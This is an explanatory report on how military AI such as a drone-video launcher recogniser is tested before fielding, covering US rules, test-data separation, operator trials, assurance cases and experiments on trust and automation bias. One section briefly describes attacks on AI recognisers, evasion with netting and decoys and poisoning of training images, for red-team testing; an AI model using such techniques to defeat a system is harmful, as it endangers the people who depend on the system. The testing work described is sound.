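Each condition needs its own trials. If only 15 of 300 test images show snow and the software gets them all right, its failure rate in snow could still be 18 per cent. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, day and night, and three sensors make 120 combinations, and 299 failure-free trials of each would require nearly 36,000 trials in total. Checking many conditions also produces false leads. If the software performs equally well in 20 conditions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking unusual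 by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will.

Testers can save trials by grouping conditions they have good reason to think are alike, but each grouping is an assumption about how the software works. A tester who groups snow with sand because both are pale and flat may be right, but 30 trials in real snow would be enough to find out whether the software often fails there.

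## How a military AI system is tested before fielding

A test plan largely determines which failures, such as a recogniser failing in snow, are found before a system reaches its users. Armed forces do two kinds of testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether typical users can carry out their mission with it under realistic conditions. The US Air Force has traditionally kept the two separate for aircraft. According to the National Academies, an aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers, one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes both can enter service.

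AI doesn't fit this order well, because developers keep retraining a model as conditions change, and each new version raises the same questions again. The National Academies also found in 2023 that the Air Force had bought no modern AI through its standard process for major programmes, except perhaps in secret. Project Maven's software, for example, was added to systems already in service. The rules require the full sequence, but programmes have often skipped parts of it.

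### The American rules

According to CSIAC (2025), a Department of Defense information centre, the department's instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks explain how. The main manual for AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers operational testing and live-fire testing, which measures how well a system survives attack and destroys targets. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which comes earlier. Weapons with autonomous functions also fall under *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023).

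The manual and the guidebook appear to be current. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of manuals from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), still included the manual without amendment in July 2026. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, showed no successor to the guidebook as of mid-2026. The 2023 directive may no longer be in force, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

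The manual mainly covers models trained on labelled examples, as most image recognisers are. It excludes generative AI, and the guidebook leaves most of that subject to a future edition. Testers therefore have much less official guidance for a language model that drafts courses of action than for one that recognises vehicles.

The directive also may not cover every recogniser. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that cues potential targets to operators, but it excludes systems that aren't weapons. It would clearly cover a recogniser built into an armed drone, but might not cover one on an analyst's computer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that people still read the directive as being about drones and munitions, and that any software able to select and engage targets by itself should count as an autonomous weapon. Coverage matters for testing because the directive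 requires realistic developmental and operational tests of a weapon, however the Pentagon buys it.

### The task and the baseline

Suppose an army wants software that flags mobile missile launchers in drone video, so that analysts can check them and report them to a commander. (All the figures for this software are invented.) The army first has to state the task specifically enough that a test could show the software failing at it. "Improve targeting" is too vague, so the statement should name the vehicles, the sensor, the time available and the person who checks the output.

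Testers then measure how well analysts find launchers without the software. They film 20,000 vehicles, including 200 launchers they placed themselves. The analysts find 140 of the launchers and make 20 false reports. The army decides that with the software, analysts must find at least 160 in the same time and make no more than 40 false reports.

The National Academies expect users to judge an AI system against how well they did before they had it, and a measured baseline means they don't have to rely on memory. The baseline also gives the army an early chance to stop. If the analysts had found 195 launchers on their own, the software would have had almost nothing to add.

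The guidebook calls for testers to help write the requirements, because a requirement such as "never mistakes a bus for a launcher" can be testable in principle and still need a test programme that nobody could run. The army should stop if nobody can replace such wording with a measurable requirement. At this stage the army knows what standard the software has to beat, but it can't yet claim anything about the software itself.

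### The operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a system has been shown to work and is approved for use. It starts as a proposal. The army looks at where its drones will fly, at what height, in what weather and against which enemy, and the developers say which of those conditions they can support. For this recogniser, they propose desert and farmland, in daylight and clear weather, from below 3,000 metres.

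The proposal may already be too narrow. If half the hours in a month are light and the weather is clear for 60 per cent of daylight hours, the software will be usable only about 30 per cent of the time. That may suit a unit that plans its own flights, but not one that has to watch a border around the clock. The border unit should stop here or ask for different software.

Users also need to be able to tell when they have left the envelope. An analyst can check the drone's height and the weather, but can't check whether an image "resembles the training data". An envelope written in those terms might be accurate without making the system any more predictable.

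Testers then work out how to cover the envelope and its edges. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* calls for tests that push a system to the limits of its planned missions, and sometimes further. The manual suggests combinatorial testing, which systematically covers interactions between conditions. In the earlier example with 120 combinations of terrain, weather, time of day and sensor, testers could cover every pair of conditions with as few as 20 combinations. They might still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as an infrared camera that fails only in snow at night.

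### Keeping the test data apart

The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to adjust its settings. Developers and testers share the third so that both can run the same evaluation of what the finished model can do. Testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It must have no examples in common with the others and should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

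The separation matters because developers who can see a test tend to improve the score on that test. With video, they can do this by accident. Two frames a second apart are different images but show the same lorry in the same light. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the model gets credit for recognising a lorry it has already seen. Testers should therefore separate the data by vehicle, place and date as well as by image.

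Suppose the recogniser finds 97 per cent of the launchers in the shared set and 90 per cent of those in the independent set. The 90 per cent is the better guide to how it will do on new launchers. Testers also need to add fresh data over time, as the manual expects, because even a secret set becomes a less reliable test with repeated use. If testers report the score after every revision and the developers keep the changes that raise it, the developers gradually fit the model to footage they have never seen.

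This testing depends on the contract. The manual tells programme managers to secure the training data, the trained models and the rights to use them, and to appoint a "trusted agent" who helps maintain the test sets. If a vendor refuses to say what it trained on, testers can't show that their test footage is new to the model, and the army should not treat the score as evidence until they can.

### Developmental tests

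The testers now run a fixed version of the recogniser on the independent footage and count its hits and false alarms in each condition. It finds 92 of 100 launchers in desert and 88 of 100 on farmland, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other vehicles. In a separate set filmed in snow, it finds only half the launchers. Snow lies outside the proposed envelope, so the programme continues, but the recogniser would go back to its developers if it scored this low on farmland.

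Test results apply only to the version tested. According to the manual, training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models. Compressing a model to fit a drone's onboard computer can also change how it performs, so testers have to repeat the measurements on the hardware that soldiers will use.

The guidebook explains that no amount of testing can cover everything, because a model can respond to small changes in its input, nobody can fully inspect a network with millions of parameters, and developers change the system quickly. One efficient way to look for weak spots is differential testing, in which testers run two separately built recognisers on the same unlabelled video. Wherever the two disagree about a vehicle, at least one is wrong, so a person can look for errors by checking only the disagreements. This method can't find errors where both recognisers make the same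 mistake.

If the recogniser passes, the army can claim that this version is capable of finding about 90 per cent of uncovered launchers in daylight, in desert and on farmland. The scores by condition also support a first claim about predictability, because they show that the software gets much worse in snow.

### Weather, camouflage and deception

In the tests described so far, nobody has tried to fool the software. The directive requires weapons to work against enemies who adapt, and the manual requires live-fire tests to include several kinds of attack on AI. The two that matter most here are evasion, in which an enemy changes what the sensor sees, for instance with netting, and data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the images that developers train on.

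To see whether launchers can be hidden from the recogniser, testers film the same 40 launchers with and without netting. The recogniser finds 36 without netting and 16 with it. Testers also put out 20 inflatable decoys, and the recogniser flags 14 as launchers. A team playing the enemy then gets a week to experiment with paint, smoke and parking places, because a fixed list of tricks would cover only those the testers had thought of.

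These scores look bad, but testers should also compare them with how analysts perform without the software. If analysts alone find only 12 of the 40 netted launchers, the software is still an improvement. The danger is that analysts may come to believe that an area with no flags has no launchers.

The programme should stop if a simple trick defeats the recogniser and neither retraining nor a human check makes up for the weakness. The directive also asks testers to confirm that developers can quickly adapt a weapon's algorithms to new data, which matters because an enemy will invent new tricks after the tests end. If the recogniser passes, the army can claim only that the recogniser withstands the tricks the testers tried.

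### Operators with and without the software

The army's requirement was about analysts who have the software, so the testers now give it to them. Each analyst works through half the footage with the software and the other half without it, so no analyst sees the same footage twice. The testers vary the order so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

| Who searches | Launchers found, of 200 | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
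|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 140 | 20 | 88% |
| Software alone | 180 | 396 | 31% |
| Analysts with software | 168 | 32 | 84% |

The analysts meet the requirement when they use the software, but they find fewer launchers than the software does alone, so they must have rejected or overlooked at least 12 that it correctly flagged. Testers should find out why. The boxes may be too small on the screen, or the analysts may have seen so many false alarms that they dismiss flags too quickly.

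The manual also asks testers to evaluate how well users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves its envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers could measure users' ability to predict the system with a quiz that describes or shows 100 situations and asks analysts, before any output appears, whether the software will get each one right. Suppose the software fails in 30 of them. Untrained analysts foresee nine of the failures. After training, they foresee 24 but wrongly doubt the software in ten of the other 70 situations. These results would be direct evidence of predictability.

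A poor result on either measure could stop the programme. If the analysts had found 140 launchers both with and without the software, the army would be buying a capable recogniser that didn't help them find more. If the analysts still foresaw only nine failures after training, the army might have to simplify the envelope or restrict the software to conditions where it seldom fails.

### Operational tests

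In a readiness review, which DAU places before any operational testing, the services compare the developmental results with the system's main requirements. This makes the review a natural place to halt a programme that has drifted from its targets.

An ordinary unit then uses the recogniser in an exercise, with its own drones and radios and an opposing force that is free to hide. An independent test agency designs and scores the exercise, judging whether the unit finds launchers in time to act. If a launcher stops for 15 minutes, but an overloaded network delays the video by 10 minutes and approval takes another 6, the launcher will have gone, even if the software flagged it instantly. Testers can add simulated launchers to the live exercise for situations too rare or dangerous to stage.

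The unit fails if it does no better than a similar unit without the software, or if the software causes mistakes that the commander can't accept. The faults then go back to the developers. A pass supports a claim about the mission, for example that against an enemy like the one in the exercise, a unit with this equipment finds more launchers in time than one without it.

### Recording the limits and deciding

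The official who decides on fielding gets the baseline, the results for each condition, the tricks that fooled the system and the remaining faults. Approval can come with conditions. For example, the army could approve the tested version for daylight and clear weather over desert and farmland, require an analyst to check each flag, and warn that netting hides more than half the launchers.

Somebody has to maintain these limits. The manual calls for a plan to monitor the system after fielding, criteria that trigger new tests, and ways to return to an earlier version if performance drops. A unit could have analysts search a small random sample of video without the software and count what the software missed. The National Academies point out that commercial monitoring and retraining tools are often designed for a constant, fast connection, which a unit near the front may not have. If the monitoring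 plan depends on such a connection, the army may have to plan to withdraw the software during the weeks when conditions change most.

The directive has a stricter procedure for most weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. Before fielding, three senior officials must confirm that operators have adequate training, that somebody will monitor the weapon and that developers can correct it quickly. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in urgent cases. People outside the Pentagon can't easily judge how well this works. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons.

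### An assurance case for the recogniser

The official needs a reason to believe that the test results will hold in use. An assurance case provides one through a structured argument that links the evidence to specific claims. For the recogniser, the main claim might be that, within the approved envelope, trained analysts using this version will find at least 75 per cent of uncovered launchers, and no more than a quarter of their reports will be wrong.

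The main evidence is the trial with analysts. The analysts found 168 of 200 launchers, which is consistent with a true detection rate of roughly 78 to 88 per cent, and 32 of their 200 reports were wrong, which is consistent with a true error rate of about 12 to 22 per cent. Both ranges support the claim, but only for the trial. The argument needs further claims, each with its own evidence, to connect the trial with the field.

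| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The footage resembles what the unit will see | Flights over six sites typical of its missions, with launchers about as rare as in the field | All the launchers had the same paint and equipment |
| The answer key is right | Testers parked the launchers and logged their positions | Real launchers from a nearby base drove through |
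| The footage was new to the model | Testers filmed it after training ended and kept it | Developers revised the model after seeing earlier results |
| The analysts were typical | Testers drew them by lot from three units | The units had sent only their best people |
| The unit will use the version that passed | The army controls every update | The vendor can change the model remotely |

Suppose a reviewer discovers that the 200 sightings came from only six launchers, filmed repeatedly. The score is still 168 out of 200, but the first supporting claim is now weak because the results may not hold for other launchers, just as a network's score on one T-72 is poor evidence of how well it recognizes other tanks. The army can film more launchers or narrow its claim. A checklist might have missed this problem by recording only that the trial took place.

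Britain has long used arguments of this kind. Its Ministry of Defence requires assurance cases about safety, called safety cases, for military equipment. The ministry also has rules on AI from 2024. NATO's 2021 AI strategy, in nearly the same words as the Pentagon's principles, says that members should test AI within well-defined uses throughout its life, but each country mostly tests its own systems.

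An assurance case can still miss a danger if the people writing it have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An army could reduce this risk by paying an independent team to look for flaws in the argument before anyone signs it.

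### How the results reach operators

Most analysts will never read the test report, so they need to be told the software's limits in a form they can act on. "Recall falls to 0.50 in snow" is accurate, but "In snow it misses about half the launchers, so search snowy ground yourself" is more useful. An analyst who hears only that the software passed its tests doesn't learn about this weakness and may trust the software more.

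Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, similarly distinguish developmental testers, who may need to see inside an algorithm, from operators, who mainly need to know what the system is for and when to expect it to work. Software that explains its own outputs doesn't reliably meet these needs. In research they review, explanations sometimes increased people's workload or confused them, and the appearance of transparency alone could raise trust.

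Training can show analysts failures they would rarely notice in ordinary work. A unit might go months without knowingly encountering a netted launcher, but an instructor can show 20 in a morning, including those the software missed. The instructor should also explain that failures are much rarer in normal use, or the class may trust the software too little. The directive requires the services to certify that operators of the weapons it covers have been trained, and to make sure they understand a weapon's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy action.

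In hands-on trials, soldiers use the software on familiar ground and compare what it flags with what they can see for themselves. They may also be able to tell testers, for example, that local farmers cover their lorries in the same netting as the enemy. Testers can then add examples of this to the next test set.

### Who decides whether a system is trustworthy

Some people would let operators' acceptance decide whether a system is ready. Operators know the mission and often bear the risk, and a tool they switch off is useless however well it tested. Special operators in Somalia at first switched off Maven. The National Academies partly agree, writing that users define how much testing is enough as much as developers and testers do. GAO, the US audit agency, wants the services' test policies to require users' input throughout. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, accepted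 five in part and rejected one.

The opposing view is that technical assurance should decide, because acceptance can grow for bad reasons. Razin and Alexander, who work on defence testing, point out that vendors gain from maximising trust, while testers should try to match trust to what the system deserves. Their main example is the Patriot air-defence system. Before the 2003 Iraq war, the US Army had tested it against aircraft in a few live intercepts, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features the tests had lacked. Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in that war, but it also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Both times, the operators had time to stop the engagement, but their training had taught them to trust the system.

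A defender of operators' judgement could reply that the technical tests also failed here, since anyone who relied on them alone would still have fielded Patriot. Some of the best warnings came from its use in the 1991 Gulf War, when there were repeated close calls with friendly aircraft. More attention to people in the field might have saved the two crews.

That is a good reason to collect operators' experience, but a poor reason to treat their acceptance as decisive. A close call is evidence of a fault whether or not the operators like the system. The people who died were not operating the system. A system that satisfies its operators can still kill pilots and civilians, who have no say in whether the operators accept it.

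The two sides could divide the decision. Technical assurance would set the limits, so that enthusiasm for the recogniser could not extend its approval to snow. Within those limits, a unit could decline to use it. The analysts' failure to report 12 launchers suggests that a refusal can also be a mistake, so testers should first look for a cause they can fix. Trials with and without the software make much of the dispute easier to settle, because they measure operators and software together.

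With the recogniser, analysts found 28 more launchers and made 12 more false reports. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what a missed launcher could destroy and on who might be in the 12 misidentified vehicles. The directive calls only for reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the force still meets its objectives. The testers and analysts have no special authority to decide what level is acceptable, so that decision belongs to commanders and the governments they answer to.

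## Experiments on trust: test records, errors and rare failures

Most operators don't test a system themselves. They hear that it passed its tests, and then judge it by what they see it do. Experimenters have varied both what people are told about a system's testing and when the system fails. Most of these experiments took place in laboratories with civilians, and few involved soldiers or future officers.

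### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, pictures of aircraft and asked them to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets had to look at the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds for each of ten more aircraft. The last five were harder, and in some of those pictures one of the three features was completely hidden.

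After a cadet's first answer, an adviser usually offered an identification, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The experimenters randomly varied three things: whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether its advice was right, and how they described its record. They told some cadets that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, and others that its testing and training were still under way. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

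The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians, in 3.9 per cent of trials compared with 9.0 per cent. These figures cover the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. They also appear to include rounds in which the advice was right, when this mistake was impossible. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted and the results are adjusted for differences such as practice scores and sex, the rates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

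Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is harder to interpret, because it seems to count every case in which a participant kept an answer after correct advice, even if that answer was already right. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice. If the advice was correct in half of them, or 258, the cadets kept their answer in 229 of those. They had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, and at that rate about 199 of their 258 answers would already have been right. Correct advice would then have contradicted them about 59 times, and they would have rejected it 30 times, or about half the time. The civilians got only 52 per cent right in practice, and the same arithmetic suggests that they rejected about four in five pieces of correct advice that contradicted them. These estimates are rough,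 because people may have done better or worse in the timed rounds, but they give some reason to doubt that the two groups were equally averse to good advice.

The experiment tested only how people respond to advice, so it can't show whether cadets would notice a hostile aircraft that the software had missed.

### What the word "tested" did

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference. The description barely affected the civilians, who changed their answers in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of cases respectively.

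(The true rates may be about twice as high. The same paper gives the cadets' overall switching rate as 14 per cent, and an average can't be higher than both of the figures that go into it. The 8.5 and 4.6 per cent may be shares of all rounds with advice, in which case the effect of the label is still nearly a doubling.)

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Listening more to a tested system is a sensible habit, since it will usually be better than an untested one. But the experimenters randomised whether advice was correct separately from the label, so the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. The cadets could not find this out, because they got feedback only in the practice rounds.

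So the experiment shows that a claim about testing changes what people do, but not that it helps them do better. A vendor who made the same claim loosely would presumably influence people just as much. A stronger experiment would make the claim true. If the tested adviser were right 90 per cent of the time and the untested one 60 per cent, experimenters could measure whether people relied on each about as much as its accuracy justified.

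*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), in which Horowitz and Kahn first ran the experiment on 9,000 adults, found that the label had a smaller effect. It raised switching after AI advice by 1.7 percentage points, mainly among people who already trusted AI more than average. The label also had more effect on people who were good at the task. Those with perfect practice scores switched about 20 per cent of the time when the algorithm was labelled as tested and 16 per cent when it was labelled as still in testing, while those with low scores switched about as often in either case. The cadets also had high practice scores, so their strong reaction to the label may reflect skill at recognising aircraft as much as anything they had learned about AI.

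Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice most. They had a 25 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could leave them more inclined to accept AI advice than no course at all. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show how one person's reliance changes as they learn more.

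### Did training make the difference?

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, but Kahn and colleagues compared two groups that differed in many ways and didn't assign anyone to training. They acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the West Point result. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless describes it as good news about training.

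The two groups were surveyed at different times, and between 2022 and 2025 chatbots became familiar to millions of people, including the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the samples are still comparable because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of participants' first answers, but their second answers depend on what they think of AI advice, which may well have changed. The cadets were also 72 per cent male and came from one country's academy, while the civilians were 43 per cent male and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, which was worth a tiny amount of course credit.

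The gap in skill matters as well. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to defer to an adviser, even one they know little about. The cadets still made fewer mistakes after adjustment for practice scores, sex, age, attitudes to AI and background in it, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. No adjustment could remove the effect of the date, because all the cadets took part in 2025 and all the civilians in 2022.

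Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on both experiments, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". An academy could test the training's effect fairly easily by randomly choosing half of a class to take the AI course first, then giving both halves the aircraft task before the second half starts the course.

### What senior officers say they trust

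Lushenko instead asked which features of a system make officers trust it. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for senior command. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a war against a powerful enemy. A computer randomly varied nine features of each description, including the technology's accuracy, its degree of independence and the number of civilians killed. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature matters on its own.

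The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared between people and machine | −0.09 |
| International oversight | No oversight | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |
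| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0 to 2 deaths | −0.31 |

Most of these effects are under half a step on the five-point scale. The officers trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so they didn't simply want as much human control as possible. Average trust was 0.67 with international oversight and 0.66 with American oversight, a difference that could easily be chance. Full autonomy lowered trust more when the system carried out strikes. Trust depended little on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia had it too.

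The effect of civilian deaths is nearly three times as large as that of precision, which suggests that the officers were judging more than reliability. A weapon that always kills many civilians is predictable, so an officer who gives it a low rating probably disapproves of using it. One officer objected to any system that killed a thousand civilians to save two soldiers. This concern is reasonable, but it differs from trust as Lushenko defines it, which is about whether a technology will perform as expected.

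In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko writes that nearly 100 senior officers gave more than 800 ratings, and that they don't represent the whole US military. When he repeated the survey with nearly 500 trainee officers at civilian universities, they were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially if those helped the mission. Surveying only one group might therefore have misled him about the other.

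### Stated trust and actual reliance

None of Lushenko's officers used a system, so his experiment measures what they say about trust, which can differ from how people act. The West Point cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59), but changed their answers only about half as often. In the experiment with the cadets, a person's questionnaire score didn't predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

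Laboratory work on automation has found similar gaps. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an automated aid steadily improved for one group and steadily worsened for another, but neither group's stated trust changed measurably. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people immediately learned how well they had done with an aid. Their trust reflected the aid's initial reliability but didn't track later rises or falls. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which people's general tendency to trust didn't predict their reliance on AI.

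The US Army has tried to measure both in soldiers. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes work with 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top war game to exercises with armed drones and four-legged robots. The researchers gave soldiers questionnaires, attached cameras and audio recorders to them, and followed one unit for a month. They also recorded how much soldiers relied on the weapons in a virtual battlefield.

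The paper by Mezzacappa and colleagues is mostly about methods, and its main finding is that trust is hard to measure. One question asked whether soldiers would prefer an AI system or a "battle buddy" to provide covering fire. When the researchers analysed which answers went together, they found one group of questions about whether the device worked and followed the plan, another about danger, and a third about how it compared with a soldier. A fourth group contained positive questions about trust that counted in the wrong direction. The researchers conclude that this version of the questionnaire may not clearly measure trust, and they attribute this to some confusing questions.

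One event could have shown how failures affect soldiers' trust. The researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups whose drones performed with different degrees of success, but the exercise ended when all three drones broke. A fault in the armed robot also prevented two of six soldiers from finishing their practice with it. In 2025 the team was still analysing its data.

Testers who want to know whether operators' trust is calibrated should therefore watch what the operators do. The two most useful numbers are how often operators accept advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. A questionnaire can help explain those numbers, but a high score may mean that operators like the equipment, think it is safe or expect it to work.

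### Trust after an error

Trust usually grows as people use a system that works, but it can also grow when the system doesn't improve. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people reported more trust in a small humanoid robot over several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same. They may have been too wary at first and then judged the robot more accurately. Still, a rise in trust doesn't by itself show that a system has improved or that its users have learned when it fails.

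A visible error quickly lowers trust. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 people watch videos in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. Twice in one 15-minute drive, the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. People's trust ratings were about a third lower shortly after the error than shortly before, and they immediately spent more time watching the road.

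Both reactions then faded. Where the swerves came early in the drive, trust had fully recovered by the end, although nobody had repaired the car. The second swerve came 9.4 kilometres into a 33-kilometre route, which left about 11 minutes of driving at the speed limit. A car that swerved at random, on average twice every 15 minutes, would have a 23 per cent chance of going 11 minutes without a swerve. So these drivers trusted the car as much as before, even though 11 minutes without a swerve could not rule out that it was just as faulty.

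Earlier studies disagreed about whether an error does more harm at the start or later on. Ebinger and colleagues think the disagreement arose from when experimenters asked about trust. A questionnaire at the end of a session comes soon after a late failure but long after an early one, so it makes late failures look worse. Adding up ratings throughout a session makes early failures look worse, because the total includes the slow recovery after an early failure, while the session ends before people have recovered from a late one. When Ebinger and colleagues compared trust just before and just after each failure, it dropped by 31 per cent for early failures and 35 per cent for late ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Oops, I Did It Again* also cites a finding that a system's first failure reduces trust more than later ones do.

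People don't always give a system the chance to regain their trust. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier experiments in which people abandoned simple algorithms after minor mistakes they would have forgiven in a human adviser. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* attributes such reactions to an expectation that machines should be perfect. In the simulator, by contrast, most drivers kept using the car and could see it behave well again. Someone who switches a system off, as special operators in Somalia at first did with Maven, gets no new evidence about it.

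To measure reliance, Anthis and colleagues had 577 participants watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a prize of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

If people had taken the record at face value, they would have bid up to 45 cents for a tool that worked nine times in ten and 25 cents for one that worked five times in ten. So the value of the tool fell by 20 cents, while bids fell by only six. People undervalued the better tool much more than the worse one. They had some reason to be cautious, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and ten examples are a small sample. But the results suggest that people can notice errors and still adjust their reliance too little.

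The experiment also tested whether it matters which tasks an AI gets wrong. In two earlier studies, people thought a system was less accurate if it failed on something easy. They seem to take a mistake that no human would make as a sign of deeper trouble. In the bidding experiment, people who had seen errors on the simplest diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen errors on the most complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Their stated expectations of AI did fall more after easy errors, so what people said again differed from what they did.

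Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can tolerate a strange pattern of failure if they can see what it is. In their experiment, the errors all fell at one end of the range of difficulty, so either pattern was easy to spot. The recogniser that fails in snow would fit this idea, because its failure is strange by human standards but easy to work around. The researchers have not yet tested the idea by comparing easy-to-learn failures with hard-to-learn ones.

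### Missing errors when automation is steady

A swerving car is easy to notice, but operators of military software often have to find errors themselves. People get worse at this when automation behaves the same way for a long time.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) showed this with 24 adults in a simple flight simulator. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while a computer watched four gauges for them. The gauges went wrong 16 times every ten minutes, and the computer usually corrected the fault. When it didn't, a green light stayed on as if all were well, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

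For some people, the computer caught a constant number of the 16 faults, either 14 or nine. For others, it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. Both the steady and the changing computers caught about 72 per cent of faults on average over the session. The two groups began about equally well, but from the second ten-minute block onwards, people with the changing computer caught significantly more of the faults it missed. They were soon catching over 80 per cent of these, while the others stayed at a low level. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned the automation off. The people who had worked with the steady computer then improved, but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

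The cause seems to be competition for attention. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a version with 40 people in which the effect appeared after about 20 minutes. People whose only task was watching the gauges did it very well however the automation behaved. An officer who approves detections while answering the radio and preparing a briefing is more like the people who had three tasks.

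In the 1992 experiment, the steady computer's accuracy made no difference, so its steadiness seems to have mattered more. But the experiment had only 24 people spread over its conditions, so it could have missed a moderate effect of accuracy, and other evidence points to one. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites work in which people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, although they still caught fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

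People trust a system less when they see it make errors and more when they see few. But a steady record of few visible errors also leads people to check the system less often, so they miss more of the errors that remain. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites an analysis of many experiments that found a similar trade-off. When automation took over more of a job, routine work went better, but people did worse when the automation failed.

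The failures that matter most in war are too rare to study easily in a laboratory. A computer that misses two faults in ten minutes is not very reliable. If a system failed once in 1,000 decisions, 40 volunteers making 100 decisions each would see about four failures in total, too few for a comparison. Parasuraman and colleagues expected the problem to persist in systems that are 99 per cent reliable or better. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites work suggesting that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours underestimate the chance of an error. This is plausible, but the experiments described here did not test systems that reliable.

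### When rare failures justify trust

More accurate software can reduce the errors that get through even if it makes analysts complacent, but by less than the software itself has improved. Suppose software gets 10 per cent of its outputs wrong and an alert analyst catches 80 per cent of the errors, which leaves 2 per cent of outputs wrong. The vendor then cuts the software's error rate to 2 per cent, but the analyst relaxes and catches only 30 per cent of the errors, which leaves 1.4 per cent. The software makes a fifth as many errors as before, but the number that get through has fallen by only 30 per cent. If the analyst stopped checking altogether, 2 per cent of outputs would be wrong, the same as before the software improved.

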